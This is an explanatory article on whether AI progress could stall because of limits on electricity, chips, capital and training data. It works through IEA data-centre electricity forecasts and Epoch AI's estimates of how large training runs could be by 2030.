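# Could AI progress stall? Electricity, chips, investment and adoption as limits

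## How AI progress depends on computing power, electricity and money

Most of today's artificial intelligence comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a very large set of examples, instead of following rules written by engineers. This process is called *training*, and its result is a model. Running the finished model for users, to answer a question or write a piece of code, is called *inference*. Both require enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips in data centres, which takes electricity and the money to pay for it all. AI has advanced largely because developers keep spending more on chips and electricity. Engineers, economists and investors disagree about whether developers can continue to do so, and about what would happen to AI progress if they could not.

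A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in *tokens*, pieces about as long as a short word. Companies sell inference by the token. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, after a steep price cut in July. Computation is measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, according to a rule of thumb in *Estimation*, a guide to the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros.

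### The loop from revenue to capability

Companies build data centres because they expect revenue from them. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) buys chips, buildings and a supply of electricity, which provide computing power, or compute. Compute and better algorithms together produce more capable models, which attract paying users. The revenue from those users, or the revenue investors expect later, justifies building more data centres.

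In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported that the company's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. (The industry often measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws. A gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Over the same period, annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. In each year, revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt.

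Friar takes the match as a sign that compute drives revenue, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But revenue could as easily drive compute, since a company whose customers triple needs more chips to serve them. A finance chief with data centres to fund also has a reason to prefer the first explanation. Probably both are true, in which case a shortage of compute would limit revenue, and having too few customers would limit how much compute the company adds.

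Companies have to spend money on data centres well before they earn it back. In the *Methodology* of its data-centre register, Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Per gigawatt of the whole site, including cooling, the figure is nearer $30 billion. At those rates, OpenAI's 1.9 GW would cost between $57 billion and $72 billion. That is roughly three times the company's annual revenue, which also has to cover salaries and electricity. OpenAI prefers partnering to owning, so other companies must supply much of the capital.

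Companies must commit to such capacity years in advance, as Friar acknowledges, and usage sometimes lags behind it. Building it also now costs more than the companies can fund from their own cash. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, argues in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the pace of building now depends on capital markets, and therefore on the returns investors expect. If investors lose faith in future revenue, they may stop lending and break the loop even while current revenue is still rising.

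### From computing power to capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80 to 90% of the performance of the highest-scoring language models to training compute. The paper covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It uses a regression to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among four causes: training compute, advances shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the individual model.

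A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute and about 83% with a hundred times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability, likewise found that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Steady progress from compute therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor every year. Buying a fixed number of new chips each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

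The 80 to 90% figure has two weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for the largest commercial models, though scaling remained the dominant factor when they left those models out. More seriously, they excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and get part of their ability from compute used during inference. The leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the exact share may not apply to them. But inference runs on the same sort of chips as training, and it takes up most of them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030.

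The rest of the progress comes from better algorithms, which let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. This progress would continue for a while if compute stopped growing, but probably more slowly, since much of the measured gain comes from innovations that help more at larger scale, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

### Two formulas

The compute that goes into a training run follows from the hardware:

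*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × time*

The third term is needed because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the chips' top speed, according to Epoch AI. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. Training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly 60,000 times as much.

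A developer can make a training run bigger by using more or faster chips, running the chips closer to their top speed, or running them for longer. The last two options reach their limits sooner, because chips cannot exceed 100% of their top speed and a run that lasted several years would produce a model that was already obsolete. Epoch AI attributes about two fifths of past growth in the size of training runs to the number of chips alone.

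Those chips also determine how much electricity the site must be able to draw:

*site power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead for cooling and other equipment*

An Nvidia H100, for years the standard AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. A data center also needs power for the equipment around its chips, and Epoch AI has calculated how much for a site running Nvidia's later GB200 systems at full load. If the chips alone draw 100 megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt), the processors, memory and connections inside the servers multiply that by 1.53, to 153 MW. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply it by 1.14, to 174 MW. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, to 244 MW. This last factor varies by operator. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which would bring this site down to 209 MW.

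Because the number of chips appears in both formulas, bigger training runs use more electricity unless chips perform more operations per watt. Operations per watt are growing 1.26-fold a year, according to the *Estimation* notes to Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters, but training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On those figures, each year's largest run uses about four times as much energy as the previous year's.

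Data centres have grown to match. A traditional one draws 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA. As of mid-2026, the largest known AI site is the one Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has a capacity of about 1.1 GW, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. By the first formula, that many H100s running at 40% of top speed could repeat Grok 4's training in ten or eleven days.

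### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity is produced or used, like litres per second, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount, like litres. A 1 MW generator produces one megawatt-hour if it runs at full output for an hour, and half as much at half output (US Energy Information Administration, *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*). A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW drawn all year comes to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. The IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for the world's data centres in 2025 is therefore an average draw of about 55 GW (485 ÷ 8.76).

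Grid connections of 55 GW might not be enough, because operators size a site for its busiest moment, add spare equipment in case of failures, and often secure a large connection at the start and fill the halls with servers over the following years. Inference widens the gap between connected capacity and average use because demand varies during the day, and a company with enough servers for the peak hour has too many for the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their capacity over a year and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030. (The 80% is consistent with the 30 to 50% above because Smith and colleagues count a server as almost fully busy while it is training, even if its chips complete far fewer operations than the maximum listed on their data sheets.) An idle AI server still draws about a fifth of its rated power.

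Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres as a whole use about half of their connection capacity on average, though they admit that the evidence is thin. Their central projection for the United States in 2030 is 649 TWh, an average draw of 74 GW, which would need 148 GW of connection capacity at that rate of use. When they raised the workload and idle draw of inference servers, electricity use rose by a fifth with no additional servers or connections. Energy and connection capacity can therefore run short separately. For example, a region may have no capacity left to connect a new data centre even though its existing ones use only half of theirs.

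### Delays, slowdowns and stalls

In a *slowdown*, AI capability keeps growing but at a lower rate, while in a *stall* it stays roughly level for years. Evidence of a slowdown is often presented as evidence of a stall, but a shortage of one input can easily cause a slowdown without coming close to causing a stall.

The *binding constraint* is the input whose shortage limits growth at a given time. A developer with enough chips to use 2 GW of electricity but only 1 GW available can run half of them, and buying more chips won't help. Once a new power line supplies more electricity, the limit may become chips or the money to buy them. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates separate limits for power and chip manufacturing because the lowest limit determines how far AI can scale.

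Physical shortages mostly delay growth. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a data centre can be running in two to three years, while power plants and transmission lines take longer. But the lines do get built, and high prices encourage people to build them. In the IEA's later outlook, bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely in the next few years and leave room for more of it after 2030. Growth ends when the reason to build goes away. In the IEA's Headwinds Case, disappointing adoption combines with tight supply, and the stock of data-centre equipment levels off after 2030. Computing output still rises in that case because newer equipment does more with the same electricity, so flat electricity use would not prove that AI progress had stalled. Delays can also end growth if investors tire of waiting.

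Investment can grow more slowly without falling. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly added AI chips was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth slowed markedly, but buyers still bought far more computing power each year than the year before.

If purchases of computing power actually fell, the total in use could still grow for a time, because old chips keep working. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average. Suppose purchases run at 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units over four years, leaving about 25 units in service. If buyers then halve their purchases to 7.8 units, the stock still grows by nearly a third, to 33. Had purchases stayed on trend, it would have grown to 64, about two and a half times its previous size. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and training keeps its share of the chips,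 growth in compute would still bring a little under a third as much progress in the year of the cut as it would have without the cut.

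## The International Energy Agency's projection that data-centre electricity could double by 2026

*Electricity 2024*, the IEA's annual outlook for the world's power systems, published in January 2024, contains one of the most widely quoted forecasts about AI and electricity. It estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 TWh in 2022, almost 2% of the world's electricity, and warned that the total could pass 1,000 TWh in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the IEA's later figures suggest a total of a little under 600 TWh for data centres. Most of the gap comes from how people quoted the forecast, but part of it was a real error, and some of the regional figures were much less accurate than the global one.

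### The range behind the headline

*The IEA Electricity 2024* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2024) reproduces the IEA's data-centre chapter, which gives a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026 and a base case of just over 800 TWh. The famous projection of a doubling came from the top of the range. Doubling from 460 TWh in 2022 would have meant 920 TWh, whereas the base case implied growth of about 74% in four years, or 15% a year. The IEA described the extra demand as "at least one Sweden or at most one Germany".

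The IEA left the range out of its own summary, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, which says only that consumption could double and that data centres could use more than 1,000 TWh, about as much as Japan uses. The summary also attributes the whole 460 TWh to data centres, although cryptocurrencies accounted for about 110 TWh of it. Journalists simplified the forecast further. The Star's *Electricity demand at data centres seen doubling in three years* (2024) kept the upper comparison, with Germany, but left out the lower one, with Sweden, and described the four years from 2022 to 2026 as three. DatacenterDynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* called the 1,000 TWh a worst case, but its headline left out that qualification.

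AI also made up less of the forecast than its readers assumed. To estimate AI's share, the IEA multiplied the number of AI servers it expected manufacturers to sell by their rated power. Nvidia, with about 95% of the market, shipped 100,000 units in 2023, which together would use 7.3 TWh a year (an average of 8.3 kilowatts each). The IEA expected AI's consumption to grow at least tenfold by 2026, to a minimum of 73 TWh, which is less than a tenth of the base case. Cryptocurrencies would use about 160 TWh, and much of the rest was conventional computing, such as websites, storage and business software.

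### How the IEA revised its figures

In July 2024, the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update* left out cryptocurrencies and gave data centres' electricity use as a share of the world's total instead of in terawatt-hours. It put that share at 1 to 1.3% in 2022 and 1.5 to 3% by 2026. This was almost the same forecast as January's in another unit, although it looks much lower. Taking 160 TWh of cryptocurrency off both ends of the January range leaves 460 to 890 TWh. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025 and will use 3.6% more in 2026, or about 29,600 TWh. The adjusted January range is 1.6 to 3% of that.

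The IEA changed its starting point later in 2024. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024* reports the IEA's new estimate that data centres used 240 to 340 TWh in 2022, excluding cryptocurrencies and the networks that carry data between sites. The January estimate without cryptocurrencies was 350 TWh, just above the new range.

In April 2025 the IEA published its first full study of AI and energy. It estimated that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. For 2035 it set out four cases. Consumption levels off at around 700 TWh in the Headwinds Case and exceeds 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case, where adoption is faster and supply problems ease. In the High Efficiency Case, people use as much AI as in the Base Case, but better hardware and software hold consumption to about 970 TWh.

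A year later the IEA reported that consumption had grown by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025. Its 2025 study had projected growth of about 15% a year, which would have given 477 TWh. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips offset the surge in investment and the growing list of planned projects, so the projection for 2030 barely changed, to 950 TWh. Because of those shortages, the agency also moved its Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years.

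The mix of data-centre electricity use changed more than the total. AI-focused data centres, those with large numbers of specialised chips, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh, nearly half the total for all data centres.

The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November 2026, focuses more on grids. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the IEA warns that surging data-centre investment is pushing the world's grids close to their limits, and compares the power demand of fewer than 100 projects with the United Kingdom's peak demand.

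### Comparing like with like

Nobody can add up 2026 until it is over, so a test of the projection needs an assumption. If consumption grows by 17% again, data centres will use 485 × 1.17, or about 567 TWh. The top of the January 2024 range was 1,050, which is 483 TWh more. That gap has three parts:

- 250 TWh separates the top of the range from the base case of about 800.
- 160 TWh is cryptocurrency, which the later figures exclude.
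- 73 TWh is left over, and is the amount by which the central forecast for data centres was too high.

On a like-for-like basis, the IEA expected consumption of about 640 TWh in 2026, and the world will probably use about 567 TWh, which would make the forecast around 13% too high. That is fairly accurate over four years for a quantity that nobody measures directly. For the forecast to come true, consumption would have to grow by 32% in 2026. For data centres alone to use 1,000 TWh, their consumption would have to more than double in a single year. In the IEA's current Base Case, they come close to that level in 2030.

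Consumption could have doubled without reaching 1,000 TWh, depending on the figure for 2022. The rise to 567 TWh is 62% if the 2022 figure was 350 TWh, the January estimate without cryptocurrencies. It is 71% if the figure was about 331 TWh, calculated by working backwards from 415 TWh in 2024 at 12% a year. Consumption would have doubled if the figure was about 283 TWh or less, which is in the lower half of the IEA's range of 240 to 340 TWh. A doubling is possible, but growth of 60% to 75% seems more likely, not far below the 83% implied by the base case.

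AI's electricity use doesn't seem to have fallen short of the IEA's projection. AI-focused data centres are projected to triple their consumption to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025. That is twice the minimum the IEA had given for AI in 2026. The comparison is rough because the newer figure covers whole sites, including cooling and any ordinary servers. But it suggests that the IEA's overestimate came from conventional computing or from its starting figures.

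### The regional projections

The regional figures support the second explanation. In April 2025 the IEA projected each large market's growth to 2030 in both terawatt-hours and per cent, which lets us calculate the 2024 levels for the United States and China. American consumption, for example, was projected to rise by 240 TWh, or 130%, which implies a 2024 level of about 185 TWh. The agency estimated Europe's 2024 consumption at about 70 TWh, in a passage that REGlobal reproduces.

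| Region | IEA, January 2024 | IEA, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 200 TWh in 2022, almost 260 in 2026 | about 185 in 2024, 425 in 2030 |
| China | about 300 in 2026 | about 105 in 2024, 280 in 2030 |
| Europe | just under 100 in 2022, almost 150 in 2026 (EU only) | about 70 in 2024, 115 in 2030 (all Europe) |

For China and Europe, the older projection for 2026 is higher than the newer one for 2030 because the IEA had lowered its estimate of how much electricity data centres there were already using. Definitions explain some of the difference. The IEA acknowledged in its July 2024 update that the Chinese official figures behind the early estimates may or may not include data transmission networks. The three projections for 2026 also add up to 710 TWh, more than the 640 TWh in the global base case for all data centres, excluding cryptocurrencies. The agency had probably combined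 national sources that defined data centres differently.

The American projection has held up better. The IEA's 2025 projections imply that the United States would use about 245 TWh in 2026, close to the original 260. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's December 2024 report to Congress estimated 176 TWh for 2023 and projected between 325 and 580 for 2028. Steady growth between those figures would give roughly 255 to 360 TWh in 2026, so 260 looks about right or too low. The IEA may have been lucky, because it started from a level that now seems too high, which partly offset its assumption of only 7% growth a year. Berkeley Lab's figures show growth of about 18% a year between 2018 and 2023.

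Data centres in Ireland used 5.3 TWh in 2022, or 17% of the country's electricity, and the IEA wrote that they could reach 32% in 2026. The IEA presented this as a high case, which assumed that most of the approved projects would connect to the grid. Press reports generally gave the 32% figure without this condition. Ireland had 82 data centres, with 14 more under construction and 40 approved. But since late 2021 the Irish regulator had been deciding on new connections based on how strained the local grid was, whether the operator could bring generation or storage to match its demand, and whether it could cut consumption on request.

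The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* put the share at over 20% by October 2024. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, which uses metered consumption, put it at 22% for 2024. Reaching 32% in 2026 would have required a rise of ten percentage points in two years, after a rise of one in 2024. The connection rules probably explain much of the shortfall. If so, the missed projection is an early example of grid limits slowing data-centre growth, and is weak evidence of how much electricity the centres' owners wanted.

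### Why the estimates differ so much

Few operators publish how much electricity their data centres use. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, only about a quarter of the world total, and the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures. Researchers have to estimate most of the rest, and their results vary widely even for past years. In its July 2024 update, the IEA found estimates of data centres' share of American electricity in 2022 ranging from 1.3% to 4.5%.

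Governments have begun to ask for data. The European Union now requires annual reports from every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. The US government's survey of commercial buildings covers data centres incompletely, partly because answering is voluntary. The US Energy Information Administration abandoned a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency mines after a court case.

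Without meter readings, forecasters mostly use one of three methods. The IEA's current model counts equipment. It starts from the number of servers shipped each year and works out how much electricity the installed servers and the buildings around them use. This ties the forecast to what factories can make and avoids double counting, since each server can only go to one place. But every step from the server to the building needs an assumption. In January 2024, the IEA put computing at 40% of a data centre's electricity and cooling at another 40%. In April 2025, it put servers at about 60% on average, and cooling at between 7% in efficient hyperscale sites and more than 30% in inefficient ones. An analyst estimating a data centre's total electricity use from its servers would multiply their consumption by 2.5 with the first ratio and by 1.67 with the second, so the first estimate would be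 50% higher.

An easier method is to extend a growth rate into the future. Small differences in the rate then change the result greatly. Over six years, growth of 10% a year multiplies consumption by 1.8, and growth of 20% multiplies it by 3. Forecasts of data centres' share of American electricity in 2030 ranged from 4 to 10% in mid-2024, and the IEA called some of them "rather simplistic extrapolations". Forecasts based on counting equipment are limited too, because the industry projects its shipments only about five years ahead. Fan, Wilson and colleagues note in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that few studies project data-centre demand further than that.

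The third method adds up the projects that developers have announced or applied to connect, and it produces the highest totals. A developer who needs one site can apply to several utilities and build wherever the first connection comes through, so the same data centre can appear in several queues. In Texas, the grid operator's queue for large users, about three quarters of them data centres at the outset, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's highest recorded demand, from all homes and businesses, is 85 GW. If data centres still made up three quarters of the queue and ran at half their connected capacity, they would use about 755 TWh a year, far more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA warns that developers may build only a limited and uncertain share of such projects.

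### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasts of runaway electricity use by computers predate AI data centres. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in the *Forbes* article *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming* that computers already used about 13% of American electricity and that the digital economy could use half of it within a decade. Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001) at Berkeley Lab examined each type of equipment and found that office and network equipment used about 2%, or 3% including telecommunications and electronics manufacturing. Huber and Mills's forecast was wrong, and they had also overestimated current use. For instance, they allowed about 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, several times what a typical one drew.

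A more careful forecast also proved too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 by 2011. Jonathan Koomey, a specialist in the energy use of computers, found in 2011 that consumption had grown by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010. The financial crisis had slowed server purchases, and operators had learned to run many virtual servers on one physical machine.

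The same kind of efficiency then kept consumption almost flat for most of a decade. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%, while the amount of computing grew by about 550%. Servers became more efficient, and companies moved their work from small, inefficient server rooms to large cloud sites that kept machines busier and used far less electricity for cooling.

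For a few years it was reasonable to doubt forecasts of rapid growth, because companies were saving electricity by closing wasteful server rooms. They can make that saving only once. In 2016 Berkeley Lab expected American data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020. Its 2024 report put their use at 76 TWh in 2018 and more than twice that by 2023, as operators installed AI servers. Smith and colleagues, from the same laboratory, project 649 TWh for 2030, about half as much again as the 425 TWh in the IEA's April 2025 outlook. If they are right, American data centres alone would use two thirds of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide that year, and the IEA's global figure is probably too low.

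The errors of 1999 and of the IEA's early figures for China and Europe came largely from wrong starting levels, which better data can correct. More disclosure would not have prevented the errors of 2007 and 2016, which came from assumptions about future efficiency and demand. Today's forecasters have better evidence than Huber and Mills did, since the 17% growth in 2025 is an estimate of something that has already happened, but how long that growth will continue is as uncertain as ever.

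### Data centres and the world's electricity supply

Even the higher estimates are small compared with the growth of the world's electricity supply. A 3.6% rise in world consumption in 2026 would add about 1,030 TWh. If data centres' consumption grew by 17%, they would account for 82 TWh of that increase, or roughly 8%. The IEA expects solar panels alone to generate about 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. A global electricity shortage is therefore unlikely to stall AI progress before 2030.

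Global totals cannot reveal local shortages, since new solar farms in China do not help a developer in Virginia who is waiting for a substation. The IEA's Base Case already allows for bottlenecks, so an outcome close to the forecast could mean that developers got all the electricity they wanted, or that they wanted twice as much and had to wait for it. Evidence of a shortage has to come from connection queues, prices and delayed projects in particular places. Data centres cluster more than other large users of electricity do. A big one draws about as much power as a steel mill with an electric furnace, but steel mills are seldom built next to one another. According to the IEA, by October 2024 data centres already used more than 10% of the electricity in at least five American states, while their share of the world's consumption was about 1%.

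## Epoch AI's estimate of how large training runs could be by 2030

Training concentrates electricity demand more than other uses of AI do. A company can answer users' questions from many separate data centres, but the chips that train a model have to exchange results constantly, so developers put as many as they can on one site or on a few linked ones. In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, enough for training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year until then.

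The largest training runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that amount quadrupled every year for six years, it would grow by a factor of 4,096. That would be about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4 was similar.

Epoch AI estimated what suppliers could deliver to a developer able to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. It left open whether investors would provide the money, so its estimate of what is possible is weak evidence of what is likely.

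### The power calculation

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster needed about 27 MW.

Llama's training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be 5,000 times larger. With the same chips, methods and number of days it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power stations in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce that figure:

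- **Better chips, by a factor of 4.** Operations per watt had been growing 1.28-fold a year, which comes to a little over four in six years.
- **Lower-precision arithmetic, by a factor of 2.** Meta trained Llama with numbers stored in 16 bits. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but which Epoch AI expected to be good enough for training.
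- **Longer runs, by a factor of 3.** The length of training runs had been growing by 20% a year. Spreading the same work over three times as many days takes a third as many chips at any moment.

Together these divide the power needed by 24. Since 5,000 ÷ 24 is about 208, the run would need 208 × 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW. If it drew that much for 216 days, three times as long as Llama's training, it would use about 30 TWh. That is around 3% of the electricity the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030, so the difficulty is delivering that much power to one developer at once.

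The assumption about longer runs is the weakest of the three, because a model may be outdated by the time a long run finishes. Epoch AI revised its view in a 2025 paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation for the power industry. The paper projects that run lengths will grow by only 10 to 20% a year, compared with 26 to 50% in the past. At 10%, runs would be 1.8 times as long by 2030 instead of three times, and the calculation above would give 9.6 GW.

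Developers could also respond to a limit on run length by training smaller models than planned. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. It warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

The EPRI paper forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, with power draw growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. This agrees with the 6 GW estimate, which implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year from 27 MW over six years. But the paper projects how much power developers will want and does not model in detail whether anyone can supply it, so it does not show that 6 GW will be available.

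### One campus or several

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and journalists had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW campus. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging.

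Even 5 GW is less than the 6 GW the calculation requires. Epoch AI made up the difference by assuming a run of more than 300 days, although elsewhere it assumed that runs would last between two and nine months. With a six-month run, the same calculation gives 6.7 GW. A developer limited to one 5 GW campus would probably have to do a smaller run.

The alternative is to train one model across several sites. Models train on text in batches, and after each batch the chips calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. Each site can process part of a batch, and the sites then combine their adjustments before starting the next. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, in more than one data centre.

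By this route, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could use between 2 and 45 GW, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. In its central case, American data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from about 40 GW in 2024 to about 90 GW by 2030. Conventional computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for a single run.

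The 80% seems high. According to the EPRI paper, AI's power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If the largest company could use only a third of its share for one run, the 8 GW would fall to 3.3 GW. But the paper also describes more than 50 GW of American AI capacity as plausible by 2030, which would raise the figure to about 5.5 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP still looks possible on these numbers, but with little power to spare.

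The links between sites are a smaller problem. Synchronising data centres around an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre would take at least 110 milliseconds per batch, which allows about 240 million batches in 300 days, far more than the run needs. The volume of data is a tighter limit. Sending the adjustments for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single high-end network switch would take about five seconds per batch, limiting the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But operators can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips, and Epoch AI expected them to build links that could support a run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

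### Chips, data and latency

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the computing power of almost 20 million H100s. (Epoch AI measures newer chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total speed.) The limits on AI chip production in 2024 were the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip supplied with data, and advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins that memory to the processor. TSMC could have made many more processors, since the two million H100s expected that year would take only about 5% of its capacity for that type of chip.

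Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year, added up the output to 2030, and estimated how much of it one developer could use for a single training run. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and new capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock of chips therefore seems unlikely to prevent a run of this size, although one developer would still have to obtain enough of them.

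The limit from data depends on how much text a model needs. Under a common rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Since training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, a dataset of *D* tokens supports a run of

*6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²*

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times as much as the largest known training datasets of 2024. By the formula, that is enough for a training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens.

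Epoch AI expected images and video to make up the difference. The internet holds about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add more than 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for poor-quality data and repeated use of good data, the study estimated a total of 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, enough for 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The FLOP range is so wide partly because the formula squares *D*, which magnifies any error in it. It is also uncertain whether training on video improves a model's reasoning.

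Models can also generate training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Epoch AI guessed that producing enough of this *synthetic data* would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. It left synthetic data out of its range. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives it more weight. Developers now train reasoning models on the models' own attempts at problems, which in effect turns compute into data. If that continues to work, a shortage of text would raise the cost of a large run without preventing it.

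The last limit is *latency*, the minimum time that each step of training takes however many chips share the work. A language model processes text one layer at a time, and at each layer the chips must wait to exchange results. Epoch AI estimated this delay at about 400 microseconds per layer for each batch in a very large cluster. A model with 1,000 layers would then take at least 0.4 seconds per batch, so it could process about 59 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, it could train on about 3.5 quadrillion tokens, or about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the formula above.

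Adding chips would not shorten the delay. Bigger batches would help until adding more text to each batch barely improves the model. Epoch AI's range for the latency limit starts at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 15 times the size of the run it considered feasible, so latency is unlikely to constrain training runs before 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
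| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Why power came first

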